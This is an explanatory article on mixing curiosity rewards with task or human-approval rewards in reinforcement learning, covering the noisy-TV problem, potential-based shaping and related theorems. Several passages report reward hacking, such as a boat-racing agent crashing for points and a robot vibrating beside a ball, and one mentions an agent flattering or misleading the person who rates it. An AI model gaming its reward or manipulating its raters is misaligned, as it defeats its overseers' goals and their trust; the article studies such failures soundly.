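# Combining curiosity with outside reward in training learning agents

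## Curiosity, outside reward and the idea of using both

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as points in a game, or records a person's opinion of what the program did. Since the early 1990s researchers have also let programs compute a second reward for themselves when they find out something new, and many systems add the two together. The combination is common in developmental robotics, which tries to build machines that learn skills step by step, as infants do. Its defenders often point to children, who explore without being told to and also respond to adults' praise and correction.

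### Reward, return and policy

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, which can change the state of the environment, and receives a reward. For example, a simulated robot might be in a corridor of four rooms, numbered 1 to 4. The state is the robot's room number, and its actions are to go left, go right or stay. It starts in room 1. It receives a reward of 10 for entering room 4, where the run ends, and 0 for every other action.

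Late rewards count for less than early ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The discounted sum is the return, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes in this form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to room 4 gets its 10 on the third move, so its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it wastes two moves on the way, the return falls to about 6.6. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to go right in every room.

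The robot has to learn that policy. Until it first reaches room 4, every reward is zero, so it has no way to tell a good move from a bad one. If it picks its three actions at random, it needs 18 moves on average to get there. In a corridor of 400 rooms, it would need about 240,000. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that much of the field's effort goes into learning under such conditions, where nonzero rewards are rare and come only after long sequences of actions.

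A second source of reward is one way to fill the gap. The mixed reward is

r = r_E + λ r_I

Here r_E is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task or from people, and r_I is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning or experience. r_E defines what the agent is supposed to do, and r_I gives it something to learn from while r_E is still zero. The mixing weight λ sets how much r_I counts relative to r_E. At λ = 0 the agent learns only from r_E, and when λ is very large r_E has little effect.

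Papers write the combined reward in different ways, so their weights cannot be compared without checking the formula. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the sum above with a weight that may shrink during training. They add that it can be read as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises extrinsic reward while doing at least a certain amount of exploring. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the common form as λ r_I + (1 − λ) r_E, with λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − λ turns this into the first form without changing which policy is best, because it rescales every reward by the same positive number. A weight of 0.5 in the second form is therefore a weight of 1 in the first.

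Extrinsic reward is an approval signal when it comes from a person who judges the agent's behaviour with a button press, words, a rating or a comparison. Nobody can judge millions of steps by hand, so large systems use a substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and pick the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Yu and colleagues class this as extrinsic reward, although a program computes it at every step of training.

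### What the agent earns curiosity reward for

"Curiosity" is an umbrella term even in the study of humans and animals, according to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022). In artificial agents, it covers several formulas that do not all reward the same thing.

The simplest recipe counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the reward is

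r_I = 1/√N(s)

which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting breaks down when the state is a camera image, because hardly any image recurs exactly. Yuan describes two substitutes. A pseudo-count starts from a statistical model that assigns a probability to each image, and infers familiarity from how much that probability rises after one more look: a small rise means that the model already knew the image well. In random network distillation, a neural network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The second network's error is the reward. It is large for states unlike those in its training, so it does roughly the work of a count.

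Prediction-error reward needs a model f that forecasts the next state from the present state and action. The reward is the distance between the forecast and what actually came:

r_I = ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖

Some versions compare compressed descriptions of the two states instead of the raw images. They train the descriptions to keep only what the agent's actions affect, so the agent gets no curiosity reward for a change in the lighting.

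Learning progress is a reward for the improvement of the forecasts and not for the size of their errors. If e is the model's expected error in a given kind of situation, then

r_I = e_before − e_after

where the two values come from before and after the model learns from the latest observation. A situation that the model already predicts well pays nothing. Neither does one that it cannot get better at.

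For information gain the agent has to hold its beliefs as probabilities over the different ways its world might work. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out those probabilities are, and the reward is the drop in entropy that an observation brings about:

r_I = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

Suppose the robot considers the door to room 3 equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Pushing the door once shows which it is and yields one bit of information, while pushing it again yields none.

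Empowerment is the odd one out. It measures how much the agent's actions can affect its future, by the mutual information I between the action and the state that follows:

r_I = I(a_t ; s_{t+1}), given s_t

Mutual information measures how much the result of an action reveals about which action was taken. In room 2 the robot's three actions lead to three different rooms, so if it chooses among them evenly, the empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. With both doors locked, all three actions leave the robot where it is, and the empowerment is zero. The other four rewards fade as the agent gets to know an ordinary, predictable world, but empowerment keeps drawing it towards places where it has control, however familiar they are.

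Suppose now that room 1 contains a television showing random static. The robot's predictions of the static will always be wrong, so if it is rewarded for prediction error, it can keep collecting reward there forever without learning anything. This tendency of an agent rewarded for surprise to stay with a source of pure randomness is called the noisy-TV problem.

Suppose the robot in the corridor mispredicts the static by 1 on average at each step and has learned the other rooms so well that its error there is 0. Staying in front of the television forever is then worth λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10λ, while walking to room 4 is worth 8.1, as before. If λ is above 0.81, the optimal policy under the mixed reward never leaves room 1.

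Caron and colleagues describe the fault as a failure to separate epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself. Prediction error includes both. Learning progress and information gain separate them in theory, because the agent learns nothing from static. With visit counts, the result depends on how states are defined. A counter that treats all static as one state soon stops rewarding it, but one that treats every frame as a new state keeps rewarding it, as prediction error does. Outside small examples, no agent can calculate its information gain or learning progress exactly. It has to estimate them, and a poor estimate may still reward static.

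### From the child machine to curious controllers

The idea of raising a machine like a child is older than that of making it curious. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He imagined the child's brain as something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and expected its education to take about as much work as a human child's. Part of that education would consist of reward and punishment, with all rewards coming from the teacher. The machine should be built so that whatever came shortly before a punishment signal became less likely to recur, and whatever led to a reward signal became more likely. Turing also wanted the machine to understand orders in some language, because he argued that a pupil with no other communication from its teacher can receive no more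 information than the number of rewards and punishments allows.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) added an internal reward and defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model of how the environment reacts. One of his earlier designs, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, rewarded the controller in proportion to the model's prediction errors. Schmidhuber (1991) argued that in a partly random environment, such a controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts, a problem later named the noisy-TV problem.

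Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress. One module predicts the next observation, and another, the "confidence module", estimates how reliable those predictions are. Both learn after each step, and the controller then receives the external reward, if there is any, plus the change in estimated reliability. This is the mixed reward with λ = 1. Schmidhuber tried the system in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the controller soon settled on the states where the model could still improve. The experiment measured the quality of the model, not performance at an outside task, so it did not test the sum of the two rewards.

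Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, tested a sum of curiosity reward and outside reward. Their simulated playroom holds a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing. The agent has an eye, a hand and a movable marker, and it needs fourteen steps to make the monkey cry out, including turning the light on to find the right block and off again afterwards.

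The agent received intrinsic reward for changes in light and sound, in proportion to its error in predicting them. Each event therefore brought a large reward at first and a smaller one as the agent mastered it. The agent also stored its way of producing each event as a skill it could reuse, and it learned the easy skills before the hard ones. Barto and colleagues then gave an extrinsic reward only for the monkey's cry and compared an agent that had just this reward with one that had both kinds, averaging over 100 repetitions. The agent with both did clearly better, which they attributed to the skills it had learned along the way.

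The result is encouraging, but the environment favored the method. The designers had decided in advance that changes in light and sound were worth noticing, and these changes are the steps that lead to the monkey's cry. The room also had no endless source of unpredictable light or noise.

The two lines of work differ on what curiosity is for. Schmidhuber treats better prediction as the aim and control as a result. Barto holds that prediction is useful only because it helps an animal control what happens to it. For example, people can't control the weather, but they can use a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Barto leaves the dispute open.

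### Reward inside the head

Barto and colleagues argue that an animal's reward is computed in its own brain, although diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward arriving from the environment. The agent in these diagrams represents only the part of the animal that learns from reward. The part that computes the reward, which they call the critic, is outside the agent but still inside the animal. A pat on the head or a word of praise is a stimulus that the brain converts into some amount of reward. On this account "all reward is intrinsic", and what psychologists call extrinsic reward is just the kind that outside events trigger directly.

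How much reward an event produces also depends on the animal's internal condition. Barto cites a 1971 experiment in which hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them after they had eaten, they ran more slowly even before they had a chance to find the food less satisfying. A fixed r_E doesn't depend on the agent's internal condition unless the designer includes that condition in the state.

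Animals do not become curious because exploring has led to food in the past. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn to associate exploring with food. Barto concludes that evolution built in the reward for exploring, as it did the reward for eating, and that the two differ only in degree. Eating contributes to survival and reproduction more directly and with more certainty than play and exploration do. He supports this with simulations in which a search procedure scored reward functions by a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. Functions that also rewarded exploratory behaviour could score higher than those that rewarded only the bare necessities.

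This gives the comparison with children some support and also limits it. One learning mechanism can evidently serve both kinds of reward, since animals seem to learn from both that way. But the designer of an artificial agent sets r_E, r_I and λ, while a parent can't set any of them. A parent can smile, praise or scold, but the child's brain, shaped by evolution over many generations and environments, determines how rewarding that is. Human curiosity may also differ from the machine versions. Ady and colleagues concentrate on the human wish to know one particular thing, such as how a novel ends. That wish stops when the reader finds out, and the reader may then look for another novel. They argue that the usual machine versions of curiosity would not reproduce that whole pattern.

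Whether the mixture trains what the designer wants is therefore a separate question from whether the comparison with children supports it. The designer cares about r_E but the agent maximises the sum, and the robot in front of the television shows how much these can differ. Certain kinds of extra reward have been proven never to change the optimal policy, but curiosity rewards need not be of those kinds. Children do show that curiosity and guidance can coexist in one learner. It is less clear that the two combine by addition, since people who receive pay or prizes for an activity they enjoy may later do less of it unrewarded, and a fixed weighted sum has no term that lets r_E lower r_I.

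## What theory says about adding a curiosity reward

An agent trained on the mixed reward may collect little or no extrinsic reward, like the robot that never leaves its television. The largest safe λ depends on the task, the discount factor, and whether the bonus fades as the agent learns.

### When the bonus outweighs the goal

Suppose an agent can reach a goal in five steps. The goal pays an extrinsic reward of 10 on the fifth step and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Nearby is a noisy screen, and watching it pays an intrinsic reward of 1 at every step, for ever. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring any bonuses on the way to the goal, the two plans are worth

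goal: 0.99⁴ × 10 ≈ 9.61

screen: λ(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100λ

Watching forever gives a higher return than walking straight to the goal once λ exceeds about 0.096. If the agent watches for k steps and then walks to the goal, its return is 100λ(1 − 0.99ᵏ) + 9.61 × 0.99ᵏ. This is a weighted average of the two values above and so lies between them, which means the best plan is either to leave at once or to stay forever.

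The threshold drops as the agent becomes more patient. At γ = 0.999, the goal is worth 9.96 and the screen 1,000λ, so a weight of 0.01 is already too much. An agent needs a high γ to pursue distant goals, but a high γ also makes an endless bonus more valuable, so no fixed weight is small enough for every task.

If the bonus instead fades with familiarity, as a count-based bonus does, the nth look at the screen gives 1/√n. Each extra look delays the goal by one step, which reduces the goal's value by 1% of 9.61, or about 0.096. The agent gains from another look only while λ/√n exceeds that amount. With λ = 1 it should look 108 times and then go to the goal, and with λ = 0.5 it should look 27 times first. The agent makes this detour only once if the count carries over between episodes, but if the count resets every episode, the detour stays in the optimal policy however long training lasts.

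Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus for information gain tends to zero as the agent collects more data, even when the world is noisy, and that the value of each state under the mixed reward returns to its value in the original task. The proof assumes that the prior does not rule out the true world and that the data can distinguish the true world from the alternatives. They cannot guarantee this for a bonus based on prediction error.

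The bonus can fade slowly. For one family of smooth worlds and one type of statistical model, Caron and colleagues find that it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the combined number of state and action dimensions, and α is a measure of smoothness. With α = 1, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data when d = 2 and 1,024 times as much when d = 8. This rate assumes that the agent samples passively or at random, so an agent that chooses its observations well might do better. But a guarantee about the limit is little help in predicting what happens in a training run that stops long before it.

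### Potential-based shaping

There is one class of extra reward that never changes the optimal policy, whatever its size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to a task to make it easier to learn. Their theorem concerns rewards of the form

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves, s' is the state it enters, and the potential Φ is a function that gives each state a number. A potential works rather like height on a hill. The agent earns something for going up and has to pay it back when it comes down.

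To see why this is harmless, add up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After N steps the only terms left are

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

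In the example, let the screen have a potential of 10 and everything else a potential of 0. Stepping up to the screen pays 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Every further step in front of it pays 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. An agent that stays for ever collects

9.9 − 0.1(0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 9.9 − 9.9 = 0

and one that leaves after a while also ends up with 0, because leaving costs 10. The goal is still worth 9.61. Raising the potential to 10,000 would change nothing, whereas with the plain bonus a weight of 0.1 was enough to ruin the policy.

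A well-chosen potential can also speed up learning. Ng and colleagues suggest using the value of each state under the optimal policy, if it is known. In the example, the potential would be 9.61 at the start, then 9.70, 9.80, 9.90 and 10 along the path, and 0 once the episode is over. Each step towards the goal except the last then earns a shaping reward of 0, while standing still at the start earns −0.096 immediately. On the last step, the goal's reward of 10 cancels the drop in potential. The agent can therefore tell good moves from bad ones before it has ever reached the goal.

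This helps explain some older failures. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each lap without ever reaching the goal. If the reward had been based on a potential, the bicycle would have lost on the way back round the circle what it had gained on the way out. They also describe a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

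Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, the potential form is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other bonus makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. It may still be harmless in others, as in the example above, where the noisy screen does no damage when λ = 0.05. But the designer has to know something about the task to be sure a bonus is harmless, and curiosity rewards are most useful where the designer knows little.

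### Why most curiosity rewards fall outside it

The potential in the 1999 theorem depends only on the current state, whereas a novelty bonus depends on the agent's whole history. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, note that almost no intrinsic reward in the literature depends only on a single step from one state to the next. The usual bonuses also reward the agent for entering an unfamiliar place without penalizing it for leaving.

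The theorem covers runs that never end and runs that end in a single fixed final state, but not episodes that stop after a set time. If an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the total reward, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to be when time runs out. Suppose the example stops after ten steps and the screen's potential is 12. An agent standing at the screen at the end keeps 0.99¹⁰ × 12 ≈ 10.9, which is more than the goal is worth. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero on the last step solves this by removing the leftover term.

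Forbes and colleagues extend that idea to bonuses that depend on history. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, gives the agent the curiosity bonus at each step until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the discounted sum of the bonuses. The total intrinsic return over a complete episode is therefore zero for every policy, so the optimal policies are those of the original task. The proof requires that the bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. Counts, prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition, but empowerment does not, because it measures what the agent could do next.

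Forbes and colleagues argue that the bonuses can help even if they always cancel, because the offsetting penalty comes so late that the agent takes a long time to connect it with the exploration that caused it. In the meantime, the agent keeps exploring. The method therefore relies on the agent learning this connection slowly, and it loses its benefit when the agent learns it too soon.

Their experiments show both outcomes. In a small grid world, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1, with at most 640 steps per episode. The bonus for the nth visit to a place within an episode was α/n, where α is the weight. At the largest weight, the agent with the ordinary bonus needed 6.07 million training steps to settle, and its final routes averaged 62 steps. With the late deduction that corrects the bonus, it settled after 1.26 million training steps and its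 routes averaged 51. An agent with no bonus never learned the task in this setting. At the smallest weight, where γ was also lower, the agent settled soonest with the ordinary bonus and found the shortest routes with no bonus. The corrected bonus came between them in both training time and route length.

These figures are for a version that first subtracts the running average of the bonus. Without this subtraction, an agent receives small positive rewards throughout the episode and one huge negative reward at the end, so it can learn to avoid the places where it tends to end up. In the two harder settings, the version without the subtraction never learned the task.

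The problem is worse in long episodes, because a later penalty must be larger to have the same discounted value. At γ = 0.99, cancelling five bonuses of 1 takes a final penalty of 5.2, cancelling 100 takes 173, and cancelling 1,000 takes about 2.3 million. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried the method in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very few points, and the agents never scored. The proof still held, since it only shows which policies are optimal, not that an agent can learn from a penalty in the millions.

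### Correcting the bonus only where it changes a decision

The 2025 paper replaces the late deduction with a correction at each step. Potential-based methods keep the total intrinsic return independent of what the agent does. This preserves the optimal policy but is stricter than necessary. The actions that are best for the task only need to stay best, and all others worse, when the intrinsic reward is added to the task reward. Some bonuses meet this condition without being potential-based.

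The method, called ADOPS, estimates the extrinsic and intrinsic returns of each action separately. It lowers the bonus if an inferior action would otherwise look at least as good as the best one, stopping once it no longer does, and raises the bonus if one of the best actions would otherwise look worse than it should. In the example, watching the screen for one step before setting off reduces extrinsic return by 0.096, so ADOPS leaves a bonus of 0.05 for that step unchanged and lowers a bonus of 1 to just under 0.096.

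That calculation uses the true values, which are unknown at the start of training. The practical version uses estimates of how well the agent's current policy will do. Its proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training settles only on "stable" policies, roughly those that changing one action in one state would not clearly improve. Accuracy is the harder assumption to meet. Before the agent has seen any extrinsic reward, its estimates cannot show which actions are inferior, so ADOPS has little to correct and the raw bonus drives behaviour. As the estimates improve, the correction starts to matter.

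This order may be sensible, and Forbes and colleagues built a variant that deliberately phases in the correction. In Montezuma's Revenge it beat the uncorrected bonus, which no earlier method with the same guarantee had done. One of those earlier methods reduces λ to zero during training. It preserves the optimal policy because the bonus is gone by the end, but scores in that game fell as λ approached zero. Researchers can also tune λ by hand or by constrained optimisation, which may keep an agent below the threshold in a given task but does not guarantee it.

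### What the agent's information is worth

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to taking curiosity rewards back at the end of an episode, because what an agent has learned doesn't lose its value when the episode ends. They handle the rewards' dependence on history by including history in the state, which consists of the agent's physical situation s and the record h of everything it has seen and done so far. In this model, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the agent begins with a prior, a set of probabilities over the worlds it might be in. A policy is then a complete learning algorithm, because it specifies how the agent acts after every possible experience. The best policy, called Bayes-optimal, explores exactly as much as is worthwhile given the prior.

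In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A neighbouring bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Each crossing between the two carries a penalty of 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying on the weed for ever is worth 21/0.05 = 420, while trying the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600. Many standard algorithms act as though they will never revise their present beliefs, and such an agent would stay on the weed. It values moving to the bush at only 280 because the bush is probably empty and it ignores the option of going back. A curiosity bonus for visiting the bush can make up for this mistake.

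Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state in this enlarged problem into two parts. Write V(s, h) for the expected return of the Bayes-optimal learner in situation s with experience h, and h₀ for the record at the start, before the agent has learned anything. Then

value of opportunity = V(s, h₀)

value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

and the two add up to V(s, h). The value of opportunity is what the physical situation is worth to an agent that knows only the prior. The value of information is what experience has added to that. The second can be negative, since bad news lowers expectations. At the bush, a caterpillar that hasn't yet tasted it can expect about 637, while one that has found it empty can expect 394.

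An agent that watches random noise for hours collects a long record with no value of information, because nothing in it helps the agent earn reward later. Even a reward for information gain, which in theory ignores pure noise, can lead an agent to learn facts irrelevant to its task. In this analysis, a curiosity reward is useful to the extent that it tracks the value of information in the environments the agent will meet. A designer who adds one assumes, explicitly or not, that it will do so.

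Other extra rewards stand in for the value of opportunity. Rewarding an agent for getting closer to a visible goal makes up for its initial ignorance of where reward is likely to be, but teaches it nothing about the world. On this account, empowerment does some of both. It encourages the agent to try varied actions and steers it away from states in which its actions would stop having predictable effects, such as being caught by a predator.

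The paper proves two guarantees, and they cover different situations. Both concern shaping rewards whose potential depends on the agent's record:

F = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1})

The first extends the 1999 theorem to learning algorithms. A bonus of this form never changes which algorithm is Bayes-optimal, and no other form guarantees this in every case. This matters in meta-learning, where an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on a choice between two levers that give a reward with probability 0.1 and 0.9, with ten pulls in all. Their potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever had given a reward first. It helped the outer process find the best strategy sooner when used as a shaping reward, but when used as a plain bonus it produced an agent that kept pulling a bad lever after one lucky reward.

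That theorem gives no guarantee for an ordinary agent learning a policy for one task. If the potential is the current prediction error, it rises whenever the agent looks at the noisy screen and falls when it looks away, and a policy can exploit this within an episode. The second guarantee covers ordinary learning if the potential is bounded and never decreases during training, as with the number of different levers tried so far. Such a potential must eventually level off. After that, no policy can raise it by more than a tiny amount, so the bonus cannot favour one policy over another by more than that amount. More precisely, for any margin ε there is a point in training after which every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward comes within ε of the best possible extrinsic return. The theorem does not specify when that point comes.

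The proof also requires episodes of equal length. When the potential has levelled off at 1 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is −0.01 at every step, so an agent could gain a little by finishing early. If episodes can vary in length, the designer has to add the remaining shaping rewards on the last step.

Two small experiments compare the versions. One uses Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up the far slope, losing 1 point per step until it arrives. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the car for its distance from the valley floor, it learned to stay away from the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed this problem but did not help the car learn, possibly because it lost the reward each time it rolled back. A potential equal to the greatest distance reached so far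 in training did help, and this value does not fall when the car rolls back.

In the other experiment, a world of eight states had a reward at the far end and a noisy screen near the start. When the prediction-error bonus was weighted heavily enough, the agent reliably ended up watching the screen. Lidayan and colleagues then rebuilt the bonus from two safe parts. One used the errors of a frozen model as an ordinary potential, and the other used the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test transitions. The agent now found the reward sooner than it did without any bonus, and it did not get stuck. This shows that the conversion is safe, but it is weaker evidence that the conversion finds useful novelty unaided, because the researchers chose the frozen model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the world that contained the reward.

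### Why the designer's goal may be a poor reward

So far the aim has been to add curiosity without changing the optimal policy. Another line of work studies which reward a designer should give a particular learning agent to best achieve the designer's goal. That reward may differ from the goal itself.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this in evolutionary terms. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, as reproductive success does for an animal. The agent never sees that score. It learns from a reward function, and the best reward function is the one whose agents achieve the highest fitness on average:

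R* = the R that maximises the expected fitness of an agent that learns from R

The average is over the environments the agent may be placed in. If fitness is one of the candidate rewards, R* can never do worse than fitness, and the interesting cases are those where it does better.

Their hungry-thirsty experiment is an example. The agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating briefly relieves its hunger, and its fitness is the number of steps at which it is not hungry. It can't eat while thirsty, and thirst returns at random after a drink, but thirst itself does not count towards fitness. The researchers searched by brute force through reward functions that depend on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, ran a learner for its full lifetime under each one, and compared fitness.

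The best reward function gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone, although neither state adds to fitness. This helps because the task is hard to learn from meals alone. A drink then brings no immediate reward, and its benefit appears only if the agent reaches the food before thirst returns. Suppose thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step and the food is ten steps from the water. Then about 35% of walks to the food end in a meal, even if the agent goes straight there. An agent that is rewarded for the drink itself learns to drink first, and then only has to learn the walk to the food. With unlimited time, it could learn the value of water from meals alone, but its lifetime is finite.

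*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) makes the general point that a different reward can make up for an agent's limitations, such as planning only a few steps ahead or working with an imperfect model of its world. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as on the environments, and improving the agent can change which reward is best.

The parallel with evolution is close in one respect, since natural selection shapes the reward system over many generations, while an animal learns within its lifetime which actions bring reward. No animal could learn much from its number of descendants, because that feedback comes too late and too rarely. Hunger, thirst and perhaps curiosity provide more immediate feedback.

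But the same reasoning weakens the argument from children to machines. If evolution shaped children's curiosity, it fitted that curiosity to a child's memory, lifespan and surroundings, including adults who provide food and protection. A machine has different limits and surroundings, and the framework doesn't imply that a reward that suits one learner will suit another. The search might settle on a reward function that doesn't include curiosity.

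The search also takes a lot of computation, because assessing each candidate reward requires at least one whole simulated life. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) describes a method that needs less computation for agents that learn by small numerical adjustments, because it improves the policy and the intrinsic reward together in one training run. The policy takes a small step towards more mixed reward. The algorithm then calculates how a change to the intrinsic reward would have altered that step, and adjusts the intrinsic reward in the direction that would have brought more extrinsic reward.

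Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a reward function over many lifetimes, each with a new learner that started from nothing. In one set of worlds, object A could be good or bad, B was never good and C was never bad, and their exact values varied between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged new agents to try A and C, avoid B, and then settle on whichever of the two had proved better. Nobody had programmed it to reward curiosity, but it came to encourage finding out about A because that was useful in those worlds. It discouraged finding out about B, which was not useful, whereas a plain novelty bonus would have rewarded exploring both.

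### How both results can be true

Ng and colleagues show that rewards outside the potential form can make the wrong policy optimal, and Singh and colleagues show that such rewards can serve the designer's goal better than rewarding that goal directly. These results are compatible because the 1999 theorem concerns the highest-scoring policy, as if the agent were certain to find it, while the hungry-thirsty experiment measures what a particular learner achieves in the time it has. A reward with the wrong optimum may still produce good behaviour if the learner never gets near that optimum.

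Potential-based rewards can also help an agent with limited foresight. If an agent looks only one step ahead and stands five steps from the goal, every action gives it an immediate reward of zero, so it has no reason to move. With a potential built from optimal values, standing still earns a reward of −0.096 and moving forward earns zero, so the agent walks to the goal. An agent with unlimited foresight would walk there with or without the potential. Wiewiora found in 2003 that shaping by a potential is equivalent to starting the learner with better initial estimates, which further learning can override.

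Lidayan and colleagues put a bound on how much a potential can mislead an agent with limited foresight. If the agent plans k steps ahead, if no potential exceeds Φ_max in size and if no reward exceeds R_max, then its loss compared with the best algorithm is at most

2γᵏ(Φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ))

If both maxima are 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,900 for an agent that plans five steps ahead, which is useless when the goal is worth less than 10. For an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead, the bound is below 0.1. So a badly chosen potential can do real harm to a short-sighted agent, and the guarantee that it is harmless is strongest for agents that are close to ideal.

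The thirst reward, by contrast, helps a weak learner but is not potential-based, because it recurs at every step the agent spends thirsty. If the designer made it large enough compared with the reward for food, the best policy would be to stay beside the water and starve. Singh and colleagues' search would reject such a setting if the agent used in the search could find that policy. A setting that passed with a weak learner could therefore fail with a stronger one. This suggests that the weight in a mixed reward needs checking again whenever the agent improves, trains for longer or plans further ahead. It also matters more with a capable learner that the bonus either leaves the optimal policy unchanged or fades away.

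The word "optimal" can also mislead, because even the Bayes-optimal learner does not always end up with the best policy for the world it is in. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, it should eat the weed and never look at the bush, even though the bush is much better in one world in ten. Exploring until the best policy is certain can lose more reward than it gains. How much a designer should make an agent explore therefore depends on whether mistakes during training matter, which can't be determined from any of the theorems.

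### What all the proofs take for granted

Every guarantee in this literature is relative to the extrinsic reward, r_E. Ng and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the policy that is best for r_E, whatever r_E is. Caron and colleagues prove that values return to those of the original task. Forbes and colleagues say their work mainly concerns cases where the extrinsic reward function is precisely known and accessible. Singh and colleagues allow the agent's reward to differ from the goal, but the fitness function that selects the reward must still measure what the designer wants.

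A curiosity reward that provably preserves the optimal policy under r_E also preserves the effects of any error in r_E. Lidayan and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that crashed itself to collect more points, when the real aim was to finish first. If a designer gives such an agent the points as r_E and adds a potential-based curiosity reward, the policy that collects the most points is still optimal, even if it involves crashing, and an agent that explores better may find it sooner. Similarly, when r_E is an approval signal from people who make mistakes, a curiosity reward that passes every test above still leaves the agent pursuing whatever those people approve, including what they approve by mistake.

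## Experiments in games with a fixed score

Video games allow a direct test of whether curiosity reward helps or harms. The game counts the points, so researchers can train one agent on the score alone and another on the score combined with curiosity reward, then compare their scores. If the second agent earns fewer points, the difference measures how much the curiosity reward lowered its score. Most of this work uses a set of about 60 old Atari games. Their designers wrote them for human players, whereas Barto and colleagues built their playroom for the method they were testing.

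A fixed score also limits what the experiments can show. An agent might flatter, mislead or wear down a person who rates its behaviour, but it can't do this to a points counter. Researchers also treat every point as a success, even one that comes from a bug in the game. The experiments can show whether curiosity distracts an agent from r_E, but not whether r_E captures what anyone wants or whether a curious agent would try to influence the person who supplies the reward.

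### Curiosity without the score

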